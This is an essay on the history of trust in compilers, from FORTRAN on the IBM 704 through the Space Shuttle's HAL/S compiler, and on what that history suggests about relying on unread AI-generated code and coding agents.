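# How programmers came to trust compilers, and what that history predicts for AI-generated code

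## What a compiler does and what it means to trust one

A compiler is a program that translates source code, the text a programmer writes in a defined language such as C or FORTRAN, into object code, the instructions a machine can run. In the early 1950s programmers mostly did that translation themselves, and most doubted that a machine could do it as well as they could. Nearly all programmers now leave it to a compiler, and few ever look at the object code.

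Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write source code from requests in ordinary language. People who see no need to read that code often answer objections by asking whether the objector reviews compiler output. The app developer Steve Troughton-Smith argues that programmers do not generally audit what their compilers generate, and he expects manual review of model-written code to die out in the same way. *Read the code* (2026), a blog post that quotes him, disagrees. Its author reads everything AI helps with, finds that skimming takes hardly any time, and thinks it would be hard to keep improving an app without keeping its basic architecture in mind. An earlier version of the comparison held that source code was becoming the new assembly language. In response, *I still care about the code*, an essay of July 2025, asks readers to imagine being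 on call for an application and to consider at what point they would be comfortable deploying a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines.

Both camps take it as settled that programmers can trust compilers. Whether this supports either camp's argument depends on what a compiler does and on what justifies using its output without reading it.

### One formula in three notations

In FORTRAN, which IBM built in the 1950s for its 704 scientific computer, the line X = A + B is a complete instruction to add A and B and store the sum as X. The 704 itself needs separate instructions to bring the first number into a register called the accumulator, add the second number to it, and copy the result to storage. Assembly language gives each of these instructions a short name, so one line of assembly stands for roughly one machine instruction.

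IBM's *FORTRAN I, II, and 709* (1959), a manual for the company's service engineers, uses this same formula as its example, and IBM's *704 electronic data-processing machine* (1955) supplies the numerical codes. If A, B and X sit in storage cells 700, 701 and 702 (counting in base eight), the three notations line up like this:

| Source code | Assembly language | Machine code: operation | Machine code: storage cell |
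|---|---|---|---|
| X = A + B | CLA A (clear the accumulator, bring in A) | 000101000000 | 000000111000000 |
| | FAD B (add B) | 000011000000 | 000000111000001 |
| | STO X (store the sum in X) | 000110000001 | 000000111000010 |

The service manual simplifies a little. Its second line uses ADD, the 704's instruction for adding fixed-point numbers. But FORTRAN treats a variable as an integer only if its name begins with a letter from I to N. It treats every other variable as a floating-point number, which can have a fraction and a scale, so adding A and B requires FAD, "floating add". If the variables were named J and K and the result were stored in I, the compiler would translate the same plus sign into ADD.

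That choice separates a compiler from an assembler. An assembler replaces CLA with its binary code and finds a storage cell for each name, but the programmer has already picked the instructions. A compiler picks them, following the rules of the source language. Writing in assembly language or directly in machine code is called hand coding. An interpreter produces no object code. It carries out the source program statement by statement every time the program runs. Many current systems mix these methods. For example, the JavaScript engine in a web browser compiles parts of a program while the program is running. The words "source" and "object" go back at least to the original FORTRAN manual, where IBM described the system as a 704 program that accepts a source program and produces an object program.

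A compiler can choose instructions well or badly. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes how one translator chose them for the IBM 704. The translator classified the statements and turned the arithmetic formulas into instructions, then worked out the instructions for loops that step through tables of numbers, and merged the two sets. The merged program was complete, but it assumed a machine with plenty of index registers, the counters that keep track of a position in a table, and the 704 had only three. So the translator simulated the flow of the program, using random numbers for the outcomes of tests, to estimate which paths would run most often. It then assigned the three registers so that the busiest paths lost the least time. Only the last stage was a fairly ordinary assembler. In one early job, the translator turned 47 statements into about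 1,000 instructions.

Changes like these, which make object code faster or smaller without changing what it does, are called optimization, and they make object code harder to match with its source. Wellesley College's course handout *C to Machine Code and x86 Basics* has a present-day counterpart to the 704 example, a C function that adds x and y, calls the sum t, and stores it. The compiler turns this into three instructions totaling seven bytes (48 01 fe 48 89 32 c3 in hexadecimal), and t gets no storage of its own. Another function in the handout multiplies y by 48. For that step, the object code adds y to twice y and shifts the result four binary places to the left, which gives the same result without a multiplication instruction.

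Programmers who wanted to see the output could do so from the beginning. A switch on the 704 made FORTRAN list its program in assembly notation, as IBM told its engineers, and Backus and colleagues planned an output tape in a form that programmers could alter and reassemble. They had reason to look. Early compilers had bugs, and assembly remained the "court of last resort" for finding out why a program failed, according to O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?*

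### Reliance and warranted trust

Reliance is using a tool's output without checking it, whether or not there is good reason to. Warranted trust is reliance backed by evidence that the output is good enough for its intended use. The slogan about compiler output appeals to the fact that people rely on that output, but people can rely on a tool without such evidence, or have the evidence and still check.

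In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) retells a post by an engineer who, two weeks into a job at a big company, spent the days pressing enter on code nobody reads. More than eight million people saw the post. One post cannot show how common this is, but it describes a clear case of reliance without apparent evidence. The code ships even though the engineer, the only person in the story who might have had grounds for approving it, reports having none.

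CompCert is a C compiler with a computer-checkable proof that its translations are correct. Csmith, which tests compilers on randomly generated C programs, found many bugs in the optimizers of ordinary C compilers but none in CompCert's verified optimizer. Yet *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy* (Eline, 2026) points out that very few people use verified compilers. Most use compilers such as gcc and clang, which have bugs and have not been formally verified. Their trust may still be justified, because a compiler only has to be good enough for its use, and evidence other than proof may be enough to show that it is.

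How much assurance code needs before people trust it depends on the work. Osmani, who says he helps build a coding tool, thinks it depends on how hard it is to check code nobody has read and to undo a failure the checks miss. He expects people to stop reading most code line by line, in one industry after another, as each finds other grounds for trusting what it ships. His prediction depends mostly on industries finding those grounds, and the history of compilers matters here mainly because it shows how programmers once did so.

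People also talk about trusting their colleagues, which an essay from the software company Mechanical Orchard distinguishes from trusting a compiler. Its author has worked with Claude as if it were a human partner and would not trust it in that role without close supervision, but leaves open the possibility that one might trust a language model in some other way.

### Speed, faithfulness and tampering

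A warrant must also support a specific claim. Someone who uses a compiler may trust that its object code is fast enough, that the object code does what the source code says, or that nobody has tampered with the compiler. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another at all.

A compiler's output only has to be fast enough, which it can be for nearly everybody even when a good hand coder could do better. *Many can write faster asm than the compiler, yet don’t. Why?* observes that plenty of programmers can still beat a compiler on a short stretch of code but do not bother, because every remedy for a missed optimization is unpleasant. For example, a programmer who inserts a few lines of assembly by hand has to maintain two mental models of the same program, and the insertion stops the compiler from optimizing across it.

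A compiler translates a program faithfully when the object code behaves only in ways the language definition allows for the source. A miscompilation occurs when the compiler silently produces object code that does the wrong thing. People use the compilers in which Csmith found bugs because they produce fast code, but those compilers miscompile some programs. A compiler that attempts no optimization might make fewer such mistakes, but its output might be too slow for the job.

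A faithful translation does not make a program correct. When the programmer of the 47-statement job first ran it, the output was wrong. He traced the error to a FORTRAN statement he had written, rewrote it and compiled again. The compiler had translated the program correctly both times. Or suppose that A + B can be too large for the space that holds X. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) considers what a reader could conclude about such an addition. The developer may have known the inputs would never grow that large, or another part of the program may depend on what the machine does when they do. The source code may not show which is true, but a compiler can translate the line either way.

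Tampering is a separate matter because someone who alters a compiler has every reason to leave the rest of its behavior unchanged. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a C compiler that deliberately mistranslated two programs. It inserted a back door into the program that checks passwords at login, and it inserted the code for both tricks into any new copy of the C compiler, so that they survived even when the compiler's source code was clean. It could be as fast and faithful as before on every other program, so neither timing it nor running an ordinary set of test programs would reveal the tampering.

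### From a request to a program

A large language model continues text. As Willison explains in *How coding agents work*, software converts the input into tokens, which are integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model produces more tokens, and the software turns those back into text. For example, the model is likely to continue "the cat sat on the" with "mat", and the opening line of a Python function that downloads a file with the rest of the function.

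By itself such a model can only emit text. A coding agent is the model plus a surrounding program, the harness, that lets its output have effects: editing files, running commands, running tests. "Agents run tools in a loop to achieve a goal" is the short definition that Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, settled on. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the loop for Codex, OpenAI's agent:

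1. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on which files the agent may change, and the user's request.
2. The model's output is either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder.
3. If it is a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.
4. If it is a message to the user, the loop ends.

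One request can set off hundreds of rounds. In these rounds, an agent can run its own code and correct its errors. Willison (2025), in *Designing agentic loops*, considers this ability a step change in how useful these models are for producing working code. The signal to stop is a message from the model. The agent may have run a full set of tests by then, but the loop doesn't require them to have passed.

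A compiler starts from a program that someone has already written. IBM's *Programmers Primer for FORTRAN* (1957) warned beginners that they could not give the 704 the equation 3x² + 1.7x − 31.92 = 0 and tell it to find the roots. The programmer had to supply the formula, because the machine "can only translate what was written". A coding agent accepts such a request and writes both the formula and the program around it. Many different programs would satisfy the request. One might print both roots and another only one, as the sample program in IBM's primer does, and they might also handle an equation with no real roots differently. The request is underspecified, and in 1957 the FORTRAN programmer had to settle these details. Eisele (2026), in *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap*, argues that work by agents must be specified well enough that its correctness can be checked.

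The agent usually writes source code, which then goes through a compiler or an interpreter, just as a person's code does. That step catches some errors. If a model calls a function that does not exist, the program fails as soon as someone runs it, so Willison called this the least harmful kind of mistake. He worried more about mistakes that no compiler or interpreter catches.

So an AI takes the programmer's old place in the chain, one step before the compiler. This matters for the slogan because a compiler's faithfulness is measured against the source code. Programmers who don't read the object code can still use the source to tell what it is supposed to do, but if they don't read AI-generated source code either, they have only the request and any tests. Defenders of the comparison can reply that it was never about the mechanism. In *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*,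 Haldar compares how programmers reacted and how their work changed, and finds today's debate "of exactly the same shape". He may be right about the reactions, but a similar reaction is not evidence that the new tool's output is good enough.

### Timeline

The entries for 1952 and 1953 follow Knuth and Trabb Pardo (1976), in *The Early Development of Programming Languages*.

- **1952:** Alick Glennie produces AUTOCODE, an early programming system, at Manchester.
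- **1953:** Grace Hopper and her colleagues produce A-2.
- **1954:** IBM begins the FORTRAN project in the summer.
- **1957:** The FORTRAN team reports its system complete, after two and a half years and 18 man-years of work.
- **1966:** The American Standards Association publishes a standard for FORTRAN.
- **1984:** Ken Thompson publishes his lecture on the compiler with a back door.
- **2009:** Xavier Leroy describes the verified compiler CompCert to a general computing readership.
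- **2011:** The researchers behind Csmith publish the bugs it found in C compilers.
- **2015:** Altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming toolkit, put malicious code into iPhone apps.
- **2025:** OpenAI launches the command-line version of Codex in April.
- **2026:** On February 5 Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes how a group of Claude agents, working in parallel, built a C compiler, a project that Willison (2026) reported along with a review by the compiler engineer Chris Lattner.

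## How FORTRAN answered the claim that machines could not write efficient code

In 1954 programmers had a specific reason for not trusting a machine to write programs: they expected the programs to run slowly. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, found it hard to convey to readers of the late 1970s how strong this scepticism had been. He had led the FORTRAN project at IBM, and most of the customers who heard his plans in 1954 and 1955 did not believe him. Their argument, as he reports it, went roughly like this:

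1. Existing systems for "automatic programming" slowed a computer down by a factor of five or ten.
2. Promoters credited these systems with almost human abilities, but on closer inspection the systems were clumsy and full of exceptions.
3. Writing an efficient program took human invention.
4. So no machine would write programs as efficient as a good programmer's, and nobody should believe the next person who promised one.

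The premises were largely true. The conclusion was false, and it took the FORTRAN group about three years to show it.

### What the sceptics had seen

In 1954, "automatic programming" could mean as little as letting programmers write decimal numbers or use names for storage cells. The most popular kind was the interpretive system, which made a computer behave like a more convenient one with floating-point arithmetic and often index registers. Backus had helped write one, Speedcoding, for the IBM 701. A-2, from Grace Hopper's group, was called a compiler, but at that time it mainly took subroutines from a library and filled in the addresses of the numbers they worked on. The system most like FORTRAN came from MIT, where J. Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had built a compiler that accepted algebraic formulas. It slowed their machine, Whirlwind, by a factor of about ten, partly because they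 had started when Whirlwind had only 1,024 storage cells.

Backus wrote in *Automatic Programming*, a 1958 conference paper, that many early systems ran at between a half and a tenth of the speed of their machines. Most of the running time went into floating-point arithmetic, because machines without circuits for it had to run a subroutine for every floating-point addition or multiplication. Loops and addresses took so little time by comparison that designers could handle them in simple, wasteful ways. These systems were therefore poor evidence of what a compiler could do, because almost nobody had tried hard to make those parts efficient.

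Programming systems had also been oversold. In *Programming in America in the 1950s*, Backus wrote of "purveyors of snake oil" and added that the snake oil sometimes worked. In his talk at a 1978 conference on the history of programming languages, printed as *Transcript of Presentation*, he conceded that customers' doubts about FORTRAN were "not really unreasonable", since other groups had made rosy claims for their systems and many of those had turned out to be dreadfully slow. His own group gave customers further reason for doubt by telling them for two years that the compiler would be ready in about six months. These broken promises were a good reason to demand evidence, but they had no bearing on whether a compiler could produce efficient code.

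Writing efficient programs did take ingenuity in the early 1950s, when a programmer had a problem, a machine manual and very little general technique beyond the subroutine. But if compiler writers could find methods general enough to cover nearly all programs, they would only have to invent them once, and the compiler could apply them to each new program. In its preliminary report on FORTRAN, IBM (1954) expected the compiler to beat the normal human coder in many cases, because it could apply long and complex techniques that a person would not have the time or inclination to use. Backus later admitted that the report's claims about speed rested more on faith than on knowledge.

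### Nowhere to hide on the 704

The IBM 704 made the problem harder. Its hardware included floating-point arithmetic and index registers, so it already did what most automatic programming systems existed to do. It also did floating-point arithmetic about ten times faster, which left inefficiencies, as Backus put it, "nowhere to hide".

Suppose a hand-coded program on an older machine spends 90 seconds on floating-point subroutines and 10 seconds on loops and addresses, and that code from an automatic system takes three times as long on the loops and addresses. The automatic version runs for 120 seconds instead of 100, which few people would mind. If the floating-point time falls to 9 seconds, the hand-coded program takes 19 seconds and the automatic one 39, so the same inefficiency more than doubles the running time. On a real 704 the gap could be wider, because a hand coder would also use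 the index registers to shorten the loops.

Backus believed that acceptance of FORTRAN "would be in serious danger" if, in its first months, it turned a reasonable scientific program into object code only half as fast as a hand-coded version. He wanted compiled code to run nearly as fast as hand-written code on virtually every job. The 704's main customers were in the aerospace industry, and they had big problems to run and already doubted him. The group therefore treated the compiler as the hard part and more or less made up the language as they went along.

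Three algebraic compilers, IT, MATH-MATIC and BACAIC, were running before IBM distributed FORTRAN in April 1957, partly because their developers did not try to optimize. Alan Perlis, whose group wrote IT, used to tell audiences that he could not understand why FORTRAN had taken 25 man-years when one of his graduate students had written an IT compiler in a single summer. This annoyed Backus, who thought Perlis should have understood the problem of optimization.

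### The priesthood

Backus also had a less technical explanation for the resistance. In his account, many programmers in the 1950s saw themselves as a priesthood guarding skills too complex for ordinary mortals. They welcomed small aids that relieved them of drudgery but met any plan to open programming to more people with hostility and derision.

He offers three pieces of evidence. At a symposium in 1954, J. H. Brown and John W. Carr reported that many professional machine users strongly opposed even using decimal numbers. Only three of the 21 articles in the *Journal of the ACM* in 1955 were about general-purpose programming aids. Programmers also ignored Laning and Zierler's compiler. A 28-page paper that Laning co-wrote on MIT's systems spent less than three pages on it, and a Navy newsletter that reported extensively on Whirlwind between October 1954 and January 1956 never mentioned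 it.

The opposition to decimal numbers is probably the best of these examples, since converting numbers on input and output should take little time and a worry about speed does not explain it well. The journal count could reflect pride, doubt, or a lack of results to publish. The MIT compiler may instead have been neglected because it was ten times too slow, or because it ran on Whirlwind, a one-of-a-kind machine. Backus gives the latter reason for the obscurity of an elegant system that David Wheeler designed for the ILLIAC computer, but he does not consider it for the MIT compiler. He also calls his impressions "definitely biased", and he had spent three years as a target of the scorn he describes.

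The two explanations predict different reactions to a compiler that produced fast code. Programmers who were protecting their standing should have resisted it more, because a good compiler threatened them more than a bad one, while programmers who doubted the speed should have come to accept it. In early 1957, once the full system began to generate object programs, a number of sites that had shown little interest became interested, and within about a year many of them depended on it. That favours the technical explanation, although programmers were not the only people deciding, since managers paid for the machines. Ryckman, in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, recalled that at General Motors, where he supervised computer operations, much of the FORTRAN work came from groups outside the programming staff, who could use it even if the programmers remained unconvinced. Some programmers did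 hold out, including J. A. N. Lee, who chaired the 1978 session and admitted when introducing Backus that he had still been steadfastly resisting algebraic languages in 1959.

### How the compiler competed with hand coders

Much of the running time of a scientific program on the 704 depended on how it found numbers in tables. Take a table A with 20 rows, which the machine stores column by column. A(I,J) is the number in row I and column J. To find its position from scratch, the program starts at A(1,1) and moves on by

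(I − 1) + 20 × (J − 1)

places. (FORTRAN actually stored tables in descending order of address, which changes the sign and nothing else.) This takes a multiplication at every reference. Hand coders usually avoided it. If a loop runs along row 3, the distance from A(1,1) goes 2, 22, 42, 62, so it is enough to add 20 to the last position.

The compiler had to find out when it could do the same. Programmers wrote most loops with a DO statement: DO 5 J = 1, 10 means "repeat everything down to statement 5, with J equal to 1, then 2, and so on up to 10". Robert Nelson and Irving Ziller, who designed and wrote this section of the compiler, made it work along these lines:

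1. For each reference to a table, determine which subscripts a DO statement controls.
2. Where a DO controls the subscript, work out how far the position moves at each repetition and compile an instruction that adds this amount.
3. Where the program sets a subscript in some other way, such as by a formula, compile instructions that calculate the position afresh whenever the subscript gets a new value.
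4. Move calculations out of inner loops into outer ones where the flow of the program permits.
5. If a nest of loops amounts to running through a table in storage order, treat it as one long sequential scan.

The amount to add can be less obvious than 20. Backus and colleagues give the example A(2\*I+1, 4\*J+3, 6\*K+5). If the first two dimensions of the table are 10 and 10, raising K by one moves the reference 6 × 10 × 10 = 600 places, whatever the values of I and J.

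The group deliberately relied on DO statements as a shortcut. A formula such as J = J + 1 also changes J by equal steps, but the group judged such changes impractical to track, so a programmer who built a loop out of tests and jumps got slower code. Even with the shortcut, the number of cases grew exponentially with the number of subscripts, so FORTRAN allowed no more than three. Backus denied the common assumption that the limit came from the 704's three index registers.

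Those three registers were a problem of their own, and the reason why the compiler simulated the flow of each program. Nelson and Ziller had meant to choose the registers themselves, but they soon saw that it would not be easy to do well on top of everything else. Backus proposed that they write code as if the supply were unlimited and leave the fitting to later sections of the compiler. Lois Haibt wrote the simulation, and Sheldon Best, on loan from MIT, wrote the section that assigns the registers. In detail, the two sections do the following:

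1. Divide the program into basic blocks, stretches of code with one way in and one way out.
2. Simulate a run of the program and count how often control passes from one block to another. A programmer who knew that one outcome of a test was likelier could supply a FREQUENCY statement to weight the random numbers that settle it.
3. Begin with the busiest link between two blocks, extend it forwards and backwards along the busiest paths, and assign real registers there.
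4. When the code needs a position that none of the three registers holds, look ahead in the program and replace the one that will do least harm. Save the old position first if it has changed since the last save.
5. Go on to the busiest link that remains, and where two stretches disagree about which register holds what, rename registers or add loading instructions between them.

If the registers hold positions p, q and r, and the program next needs s, p, q and r, in that order, the best choice is to replace r, because the program needs it last. For code without branches, Best's rule matched one that the computer scientist Belady proved optimal a decade later. The compiler dealt with the busy paths first, so most of the extra loading and saving fell on paths that the program seldom took.

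When the first fragments of object code came out in 1956, the group's own programmers often thought the compiler had made an error, then studied the code and found that it was correct. Jumps appeared that matched no statement in the source, and the same DO statement might produce no instructions in one place and several scattered groups of them in another. These optimizations made the code efficient but harder to check by reading. McJones's archive, *History of FORTRAN and FORTRAN II*, includes a later account in which users decided that the code was wrong because it was so good. It also includes a Livermore programmer's recollection that about ten years passed before any other compiler optimized as well, which agrees with Backus's own estimate.

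### What the first users reported

IBM's *Programmer's Reference Manual*, dated October 15, 1956, stated that object programs would be "nearly as efficient as those written by good programmers". IBM had no users to support this claim yet, because it did not ship the compiler until the following April.

The earliest figures came from the FORTRAN group itself. The programmer of the 47-statement job had taken a one-day course. He wrote the program in four hours, and the 704 compiled it in six minutes. He thought hand coding might have taken three days, plus an unknown amount of debugging time, and that the resulting program would not have run appreciably faster. Nobody wrote the hand-coded version, so the three days and the equal speed are both his estimates. Backus and colleagues warned that a single case is seldom a good measure of a system, particularly when its developers choose the case.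 They estimated that FORTRAN had cut coding time by a factor of 4 to 20 for their first programs in general, but added that it was difficult to estimate accurately.

The Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that did a lot of contract programming, had better cost records. It had tracked programming time and the machine time spent on debugging for many jobs in assembly language and many others in FORTRAN. In his 1958 paper, Backus reported its finding that a debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much when it came from FORTRAN. He does not give the number of jobs, and if the easier ones went to FORTRAN, the saving would look larger than it was. Cost per instruction can also mislead, because a compiler that pads its output makes each instruction cheaper without making the job cheaper. If compiled programs were 20 percent longer than hand-coded ones, a quarter of the cost per instruction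 would mean 30 percent of the cost per job. Backus says, however, that the two kinds of program were about the same length.

Most other 704 sites could not give accurate figures on programming costs, but they could say what they used. In an April 1958 survey of 26 installations, more than half used FORTRAN for more than half of their problems, and almost all used it for some. Many used it for at least 80 percent of their work, especially newer installations, which may have had fewer old programs and habits to keep. By that autumn, about 60 installations had the compiler. Backus does not explain why the survey covered those 26, and keen users may have been more likely to answer. The survey measured reliance on FORTRAN rather than the efficiency of its code, but these users paid for their machine time and would have noticed a compiler that wasted half of it.

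The account from General Motors is more persuasive, because Ryckman worked for a customer and included the less favorable results. Within eight months of the compiler's arrival, FORTRAN programs made up 40 percent of the load on the company's 704. FORTRAN cut the effort of programming and coding, excluding analysis of the problem, by a factor of between 5 and 10. But the total cost of a typical assignment, including people and computer time for programming, compiling, recompiling and debugging, fell only by a factor of 2½. Ryckman was speaking two decades later, though he had gone back to the archives. He recognized that the figures were imprecise, because programs soon grew too large and complex to compare directly with the old ones.

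None of these reports compares the running times of compiled and hand-coded versions of the same program. But Backus said in 1958 that users had found the two about equally fast, and people who would have suffered from slow code kept using the compiler. I think this is decent evidence that the compiled code was fast enough for most of them, though not proof that it matched hand-written code.

FORTRAN failed to keep IBM's 1954 promise that it "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging". Backus later called his group "hopelessly optimistic" about debugging, and that optimism hurt the first release, which was weak at finding programmers' errors. It reported a missing parenthesis as a "non-zero level reduction". General Motors also ran into many translation errors, which IBM spent much of 1957 repairing. Programs of more than 300 or 400 statements were typically too expensive to compile,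 test and recompile until FORTRAN II, in 1958, let programmers compile them in pieces.

### When slower code would still have paid

Backus's own figures allow a rough check on whether he was right to worry so much about compiled code running at half speed. He estimated that programming and debugging made up between half and three quarters of the cost of solving a problem with hand coding. This fits his later estimate that in 1954 programmers cost a computer center at least as much as the computer, and that debugging used a quarter to a half of the computer's time.

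Call the whole cost of a hand-coded job 1, and let *p* be the share that goes on programming and debugging. Running the finished program costs the rest, 1 − *p*. A compiler that cuts programming and debugging fourfold reduces their cost to *p*/4. If its object code takes *s* times as long to run, running costs *s*(1 − *p*). The two methods break even when

*p*/4 + *s*(1 − *p*) = 1, or *s* = (1 − *p*/4) / (1 − *p*).

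For *p* = 1/2 this gives 0.875/0.5 = 1.75, and for *p* = 3/4 it gives 0.8125/0.25 = 3.25. The table also includes the saving General Motors found, an imaginary compiler that makes programming free, and a job where most of the money goes to running the program.

| Share of cost in programming and debugging | Break-even slowdown, cost cut 2½ times | Cost cut 4 times | Programming free |
|---|---|---|---|
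| 3/4 | 2.8 | 3.25 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 1.6 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 1/10 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.11 |

The last column shows that the sceptics were right about the early systems. Code that ran five or ten times slower would have lost money on jobs like these even if programming had been free. For code that ran at half speed, the result depended on programming's share of the cost. If the compiler cut programming costs to a quarter, a job would have cost about 12 percent more where programming had been half the total, and about 31 percent less where it had been three quarters. Plenty of sites could therefore have saved money with a compiler whose code ran at half speed, which was the outcome Backus feared.

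Still, I think the fear was reasonable. The shares are averages, and a large program that runs for months looks more like the bottom row, where a slowdown of 8 percent uses up the whole saving. Slow object code also lengthens test runs, which would have reduced the fourfold saving and made the true break-even points lower. IBM had also told customers in 1954 that debugging took up half of a computer's usable time and that FORTRAN would almost double the computer's output by freeing that time, but code that ran at half speed would have cancelled that gain.

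In the discussion after the 1978 talk, Aaron Finerman, who had been a sceptical manager in the 1950s, asked why people had accepted FORTRAN so fast. According to the *Transcript of Question and Answer Section*, Backus answered that there were a zillion reasons but "mainly it was economics". He said it was a proposition you couldn't refuse unless you had problems of a special kind. His answer is consistent with his earlier insistence on speed. If compiled code runs about as fast as hand-written code, a fourfold saving cuts the cost of a job to between 44 and 63 percent of what it was, and a manager does not need to work out a break-even point.

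### The same sum for AI-generated code

Backus gave his 1958 paper at a symposium on the mechanization of thought processes, and he expected progress in that field to let people "communicate requests for programs with increasing ease and brevity". Coding agents now accept such requests. The break-even calculation still applies to them, however much programming effort the productivity studies find they save, but running time is no longer the obvious thing to weigh against that saving. An ordinary compiler or interpreter still handles the source code, so the main risk to speed is that the AI chooses a slow method, as a person can, and timing the program will usually reveal that. The work of checking the code, and the faults that checking misses, are likely to offset more of the saving.

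A 704 user could find out how much slower compiled code was by running the program and timing it. Errors take longer to show up. Even the Service Bureau Corporation, which kept careful records, measured the cost per debugged instruction, which accounts only for errors that somebody had found. AI-generated code can therefore earn trust for its efficiency fairly easily, but this gives people little reason to stop reading the code, because a program that runs fast and costs little to produce can still be wrong.

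## How assembly language lost ground after 1958

In 1956, when members of the FORTRAN group mistook their own compiler's correct output for an error, they could ask Robert Nelson or Irving Ziller to work out what the loops were doing, or Peter Sheridan to explain why a formula no longer looked like the one in the source. Customers had no such help. Backus and Heising report in their 1964 paper *FORTRAN* that users inspected the object programs, found them acceptable and gradually used the system more.

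Those users had learned that compiled code was good enough for scientific work on a large IBM machine. Programmers elsewhere had less memory, tighter deadlines or worse compilers. Programmers in each field had to find out whether compiled code was good enough for their own work, and in some fields assembly language lasted for decades.

### Scientific programs and their inner loops

Scientific programmers accepted FORTRAN II as soon as it came out in 1958, and by 1961 it had so many users that IBM began work on a richer language with completely new compilers. But many programmers still used assembly for the short stretches of code where a program spent most of its time. The forum thread *When to do optimization?* reproduces a 1974 passage in which the computer scientist Donald Knuth called this standard procedure and hoped that it would die out. Knuth had been trying for about 15 years to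 work out how to write a compiler that produced top-quality code. He still considered most of the hand-written programs in his books much more efficient than anything a compiler could produce, according to an extract in Bernstein's *Writing high-speed software*.

Hand coding was worthwhile only for small pieces of a program. A programmer who worked on the CDC 6600, a 1960s supercomputer, recalls in the discussion-group post *FTN Compiler* that hand-tuned inner loops consistently beat the machine's optimizing FORTRAN compiler. The programmer doubted that a large hand-written program would have beaten it, because nobody would have had time to tune all of the code.

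Programmers also didn't need to write a whole program in assembly to make it fast. Dongarra and Hinds (1979), in *Unrolling Loops in FORTRAN*, start from the common observation that about 3 percent of the source code uses most of the processor's time. If that part accounts for 80 percent of a run and hand coding doubles its speed, the program finishes in 60 percent of the original time, with 97 percent of it still in FORTRAN. They also offered a way to speed up the busy part without assembly. A loop that multiplies 1,000 pairs of numbers normally checks 1,000 times whether it has finished. If the programmer writes out four multiplications in the loop body, it checks only 250 times, and the compiler still chooses the instructions.

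### Business data processing

COBOL, a language for business programs, appeared in 1960 with the backing of the US Defense Department. Data processing staff at ICI, a British chemical company with about 100,000 employees, used it very little before IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. Michael Sykes, who managed programming services at ICI, explained why in a talk printed in Logicon's *Proceedings of PL/I Seminars* (1968). Computers cost about the same in Britain as in the United States, but programmers cost much less, so a comparable program cost about half as much to write in Britain.

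The break-even calculation for FORTRAN gives a rough idea of how much this mattered. For a job that cost as much to program as to run, halving the cost of programming lowers the break-even limit from 1.75 to about 1.4.

ICI turned towards high-level languages because it planned a system that would process customers' orders, allocate goods from stock and notify the warehouse. Sykes expected the program to be huge and never complete, because the company would always want to alter it. Speed was still a worry, since a thousand orders at a minute each would take nearly 17 hours.

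A company's official language could also differ from the one its programmers used. Douglas McIlroy recalls on Multicians, a website of developers' recollections, that when Victor Vyssotsky took over business data processing at Bell Labs, his predecessor assured him it was a COBOL shop. Vyssotsky walked around and found that FORTRAN was overwhelmingly dominant. Backus and Heising thought FORTRAN poorly suited to large-scale business work, though some sites managed by adding hand-coded subroutines. Two companies are too few to date the move away from assembly language across the whole field, but at ICI the expense of writing and altering programs seems to have mattered more than the existence of a suitable language.

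### A contest for the Space Shuttle

Programmers wrote most of the Space Shuttle's flight software in a language called HAL/S. The compiler's specification allowed its code to take at most 15 percent more memory or time than hand-written assembly, and IBM, which was writing much of the software, had based its estimates on that figure. Intermetrics' *On the Performance of the HAL/S-FC Compiler* (1975) describes how the company that developed the compiler, its main user and NASA tested it:

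1. Intermetrics and IBM agreed on 14 routines, mostly existing Shuttle code for guidance, displays and systems management.
2. A separate IBM team rewrote each routine in assembly for the Shuttle's computer, while Intermetrics improved the HAL/S versions.
3. Each assembly routine had to work as a complete substitute for the HAL/S one, with the same data, and a simulator timed both.
4. The teams saw each other's work, borrowed ideas and kept rewriting until NASA's inspection in July 1975.

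The results below include one display routine that both teams improved again after the inspection. Sizes are in half-words of memory and times in microseconds.

| Test | Size, compiled | Size, assembly | Time, compiled | Time, assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 routines | 2,421 | 2,195 | 26,048 | 24,196 |
| Display routine, at the inspection | 166 | 214 | 303.5 | 320.9 |
| Display routine, some weeks later | 144 | 130 | 161.5 | 143.3 |

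Intermetrics averaged the results in several ways and put the compiled code at 11 to 13 percent larger and 9 to 11 percent slower than the hand-written assembly. NASA accepted the compiler. Intermetrics had an interest in the outcome, but a rival team wrote the assembly and the report includes the less flattering figures. For example, in the routines that used no libraries, compiled code was between 10.6 and 17 percent slower, depending on the method of averaging. Some of the other routines spent much of their time in library code that was also hand-written assembly.

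The display routine shows how much the quality of hand-written assembly depends on the programmer. At the inspection, the compiler's version was smaller and faster than the assembly version. A few weeks later, IBM had more than halved the assembly version's running time, making it faster than the compiler's.

How people wrote the HAL/S source mattered more than the compiler did. Rewriting the source cut the size of a typical routine by about 25 percent and its running time by about 17 percent. The original versions of the 14 routines compiled to about 70 percent more code than the tuned assembly. Ordinary assembly would also have been worse than the tuned version, so this gap does not measure what a typical project lost by using a compiler. But a project with a few weeks to spare would often have gained more by improving its source than by abandoning the compiler.

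### Operating systems

NASA and IBM had already decided to write the Shuttle's operating system in assembly. Assembly had been the usual choice for operating systems in the early 1960s, because developers thought compiled code was too inefficient for a program that every other program depended on. Burroughs was an exception and wrote the operating system of its B5000 in a dialect of Algol. At MIT, the developers of the time-sharing system CTSS wrote almost all of its supervisor, the central part, in assembly. They used a compiler for the scheduler so that they could experiment safely with scheduling. Fernando Corbató, who led the work, said the compiled code was effective but too large for the limited memory.

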